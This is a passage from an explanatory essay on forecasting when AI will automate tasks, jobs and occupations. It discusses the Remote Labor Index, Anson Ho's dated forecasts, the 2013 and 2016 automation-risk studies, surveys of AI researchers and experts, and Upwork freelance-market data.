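The mix of projects may also cause the score to depart from its earlier trend. The Center for AI Safety found that an agent's success on the RLI depends little on how long a project takes a person, so agents may not progress steadily from short projects to long ones. If agents mastered the kinds of work that make up 45% of the projects but remained unable to transcribe music or test video games, the score would level off near 45%, whatever the earlier trend. It could also jump if one new skill, such as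 operating 3D software properly, allowed agents to complete many more projects.

### Anson Ho's dated forecasts

Trends like this are rarely available for the duties of one person's job. For the three tasks he tested in February 2026, Ho gave his own probabilities in Epoch AI's newsletter that an AI would do each one well enough for him to use the result:

| Task | Done by the end of 2026 | Even chance |
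|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page for an economic model | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write a newsletter article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two publishing platforms | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho based his forecast for the web page on METR's trend for software. Epoch AI expected models to complete day-long software tasks about half the time by the end of 2026, and Ho guessed that the page would take a person several days.

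The publishing task involves clicking through websites. Ho cites a finding that models' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on METR's main tasks, though they grow at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. A five-hour horizon on the main tasks would therefore correspond to 3 to 7.5 minutes on visual computer use. The publishing task takes Ho two hours, which is 16 to 40 times longer, so models would need between 4 and 5.3 more doublings. That would take until between early and late 2028, which fits his date.

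He had no trend to use for writing and called his method "vibes-based forecasting". One of his reasons for a late date is that AI companies have a stronger commercial incentive to work on coding. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, against about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, so total pay in software engineering is roughly nine times as high. It is also harder to measure whether writing has improved.

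None of the 50%-probability dates has arrived, and the year-end forecasts don't resolve for a few weeks. The closest evidence comes from Epoch's later tests, which included interactive data tools and short reports. No model met the staff standard in October or, as Hong found, in November. These results are consistent with Ho's low probabilities for 2026, but they can't show whether those probabilities are right because the tasks were different.

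Even a direct check at the end of the year would provide little evidence about Ho's later dates. If the three outcomes are independent, his numbers imply a 77% chance that AI fails at all three tasks by then. Three failures would favour Ho by about six to one over someone who had given each task even odds, which implies a 12.5% chance of three failures. But they would slightly favour someone who had given each task a 1% chance of success over Ho, because that forecast implies a 97% chance of three failures. The rise in the best RLI score from about 4% to 41% since February is weak evidence that his 2028 dates are too late.

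### Bottlenecks that move

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job in early 2029, even if all three forecasts come true. The tasks he chose aren't the hardest parts of his job, and he expects to spend his time on others once AI can do them. He expects the next year or two to look much like the present. Between 2027 and 2029, he thinks AI will take over large parts of his current work, while he manages several AIs, works around their odd weaknesses and does more of the high-level thinking. He expects the job itself to end "a handful" of years after that.

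Ho's argument depends partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy. For example, agents that could write working code failed at copying footnotes. If people can't predict which tasks will be difficult for AI, they can't list the ones that will hold it back next. Ho concludes that people who reduce a job to one activity, and then predict when AI will do that activity, will usually predict automation too early.

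This is a good reason to distrust an automation date based on three tasks, but a weaker reason to expect employment to last, because the new bottleneck might need fewer people. If asking good follow-up questions becomes the hard part of making a podcast, the podcast will still need an interviewer but may not need the staff who used to prepare the questions.

Speed also matters, because workers have to move into new tasks before AI learns them, and retraining for a task makes little sense if AI will be able to do it within six months. Epoch could test the argument by recording how its staff spend their hours each year. If AI takes over chart-making and the staff fill the time with research that Epoch would pay for anyway, the bottleneck has moved as Ho expects. If the freed time produces little of value, Epoch would eventually have a reason to hire fewer people.

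### Forecasts for tasks, jobs and occupations

Studies that seem to answer the same question can produce very different estimates because they count different things. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations.

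Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from Frey and Osborne's estimates but used a survey of individual workers' tasks. They found that only 9% of American workers were at high risk. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation. In the survey, only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without working in groups or meeting people face to face.

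The 70% cut-off exaggerates the gap between 47% and 9%. If 50 of 100 workers have a 95% probability of automation and the other 50 have a 35% probability, then 50 count as high-risk. If all 100 have a 65% probability, none do, although the average is the same. Both studies also predate large language models and depend on experts' opinions about what machines could do, so their percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. Their disagreement is still a useful warning against assuming that everyone with the same job title does the same work.

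Newer studies of exposure have the same problem. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, but only 19% could have at least half affected. The headline figure therefore depends on which threshold is used. The paper counts a task as affected if a person could do it much faster with AI, so neither figure measures substitution.

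AI researchers' own forecasts also depend on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

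If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption should not explain the 69-year gap. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of responsibilities they would not have listed as tasks, or of the one job that would be hardest to automate. Whatever the reason, the wording of the question may have moved the answer by decades, and quoting only one date hides this.

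### Forecasts from 2026

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047. Without that assumption, the median dates would be later.

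Meeting this standard is much harder than producing work a client would accept. An AI could replace most bookkeepers while doing worse than the best tenth of them, and a single unusual occupation could delay the milestone for years. The panel also answered in April and May, when the best RLI score was still about 4%.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave much earlier dates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

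In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Patel's forecast of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 are closer than the dates suggest, because matching the best experts is an earlier step than automating all work.

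Forecasts of automation depend heavily on whether AI's progress in mathematics will carry over to other work. A computer can check a proof, which gives AI developers a clear signal to train on. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving rapidly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities.

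Role-level trials give some support to both sides. At Epoch, models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. But the share of RLI projects that AI could do to a client's standard rose about tenfold between February and November 2026, and those projects include animated advertisements and apartment designs, which no script can verify. AI has evidently improved at some work that only people can judge, at least where a client has written a clear brief.

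Patel's forecast also depends on AI taking over AI research, since that would speed up everything else. Trials have begun to test that job directly. In October, the best agents achieved only 15% of the improvement reported in a published human paper when they had to invent their own method. A large rise in that score would be better evidence for Patel's dates than further success in mathematics.

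### Capability and adoption

Even a correct forecast of what AI can do does not predict employment. Anthropic compared Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks are feasible for AI with the tasks people used its model Claude for. Of the tasks it observed over four reports, 97% fell into categories rated as feasible. But some feasible tasks did not appear at all, and Anthropic suggests that legal limits or the need for particular software or human checking may explain their absence.

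One of the missing tasks was authorising drug refills. Doctronic's AI now handles prescription renewals in Utah because the state agreed to allow it. A rule change can therefore start automation on a date that a trend in benchmark scores would not predict.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) makes a similar distinction for 921 occupations covering 148 million American jobs. It sorts them by whether they face automation risk, reorganisation, growth or little disruption. An occupation can survive even if AI does many of its tasks, because customers want to deal with a person, an institution needs someone to be accountable, or lower prices create enough new demand. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring the public about jobs, but the same argument about prices appears in weak-link models.

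Freelance marketplaces should show the effects of AI early, since a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. *Who Is AI Replacing?* found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21%, compared with posts for manual-intensive work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid more. *Winners and losers of generative AI* divided job posts into 116 skill groups and found that demand for substitutable skills, such as writing and translation, was 20% to 50% below the expected trend. Total demand still grew, but only in skills that AI complements or does not affect.

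A later study, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, found a smaller fall over a longer period. It followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). It seems odd that the effect was smaller when the AI was so much better.

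The unit of analysis may again be part of the explanation. If translation makes up a fifth of the work in a broad category and demand for it falls by 35%, demand in the whole category falls by 7% if nothing else changes. A study of narrow skills would report the 35%. Siddiq and Zhang also counted completed contracts, whereas the earlier studies counted job posts, many of which never lead to a hire.

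Siddiq and Zhang also examined how clients choose among freelancers. In the exposed categories, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. They interpret this as commoditisation, meaning clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable. Another possible cause is that AI made it easy for anyone to write an impressive profile, so clients stopped trusting profiles. In either case, AI can weaken skilled workers' position without doing a complete job in their place.

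Upwork's more recent figures show larger changes at the cheap end of the market. Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less in the first quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. AI may not explain all of the decline, since a weak economy or a rival platform would also reduce posts. Relative to the whole market, entry-level projects fell by about an eighth.

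These losses came before agents could do much of this work to a professional standard. Half of the RLI's projects cost $200 or less, and in the first quarter of 2026 the best agent completed only about 4% of the full set. The losses and the low completion rate don't directly conflict, because the RLI leans towards design and audiovisual projects, while writing and translation were among the first kinds of freelance work to decline. But clients can also use a chatbot to do the job themselves, or accept a worse result because it costs almost nothing, and a trial of autonomous agents measures neither choice. Adoption can therefore reduce demand for workers before any agent passes a job-substitution trial, whereas most forecasters allow for a delay after one does.

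AI also creates work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, reports larger budgets, more hours and new combinations of skills for AI-related projects. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while their average value fell by 13%. Together, these changes mean clients spent about 65% more on such work. But the new spending doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. Nearly half of the AI-related computing projects ask for expert-level experience, while entry-level projects fell from almost 15% of Upwork's total in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025. If the tasks left to people are mostly checking and directing AI, employers will need experienced workers for them, and beginners will have fewer small jobs in which to gain that experience.
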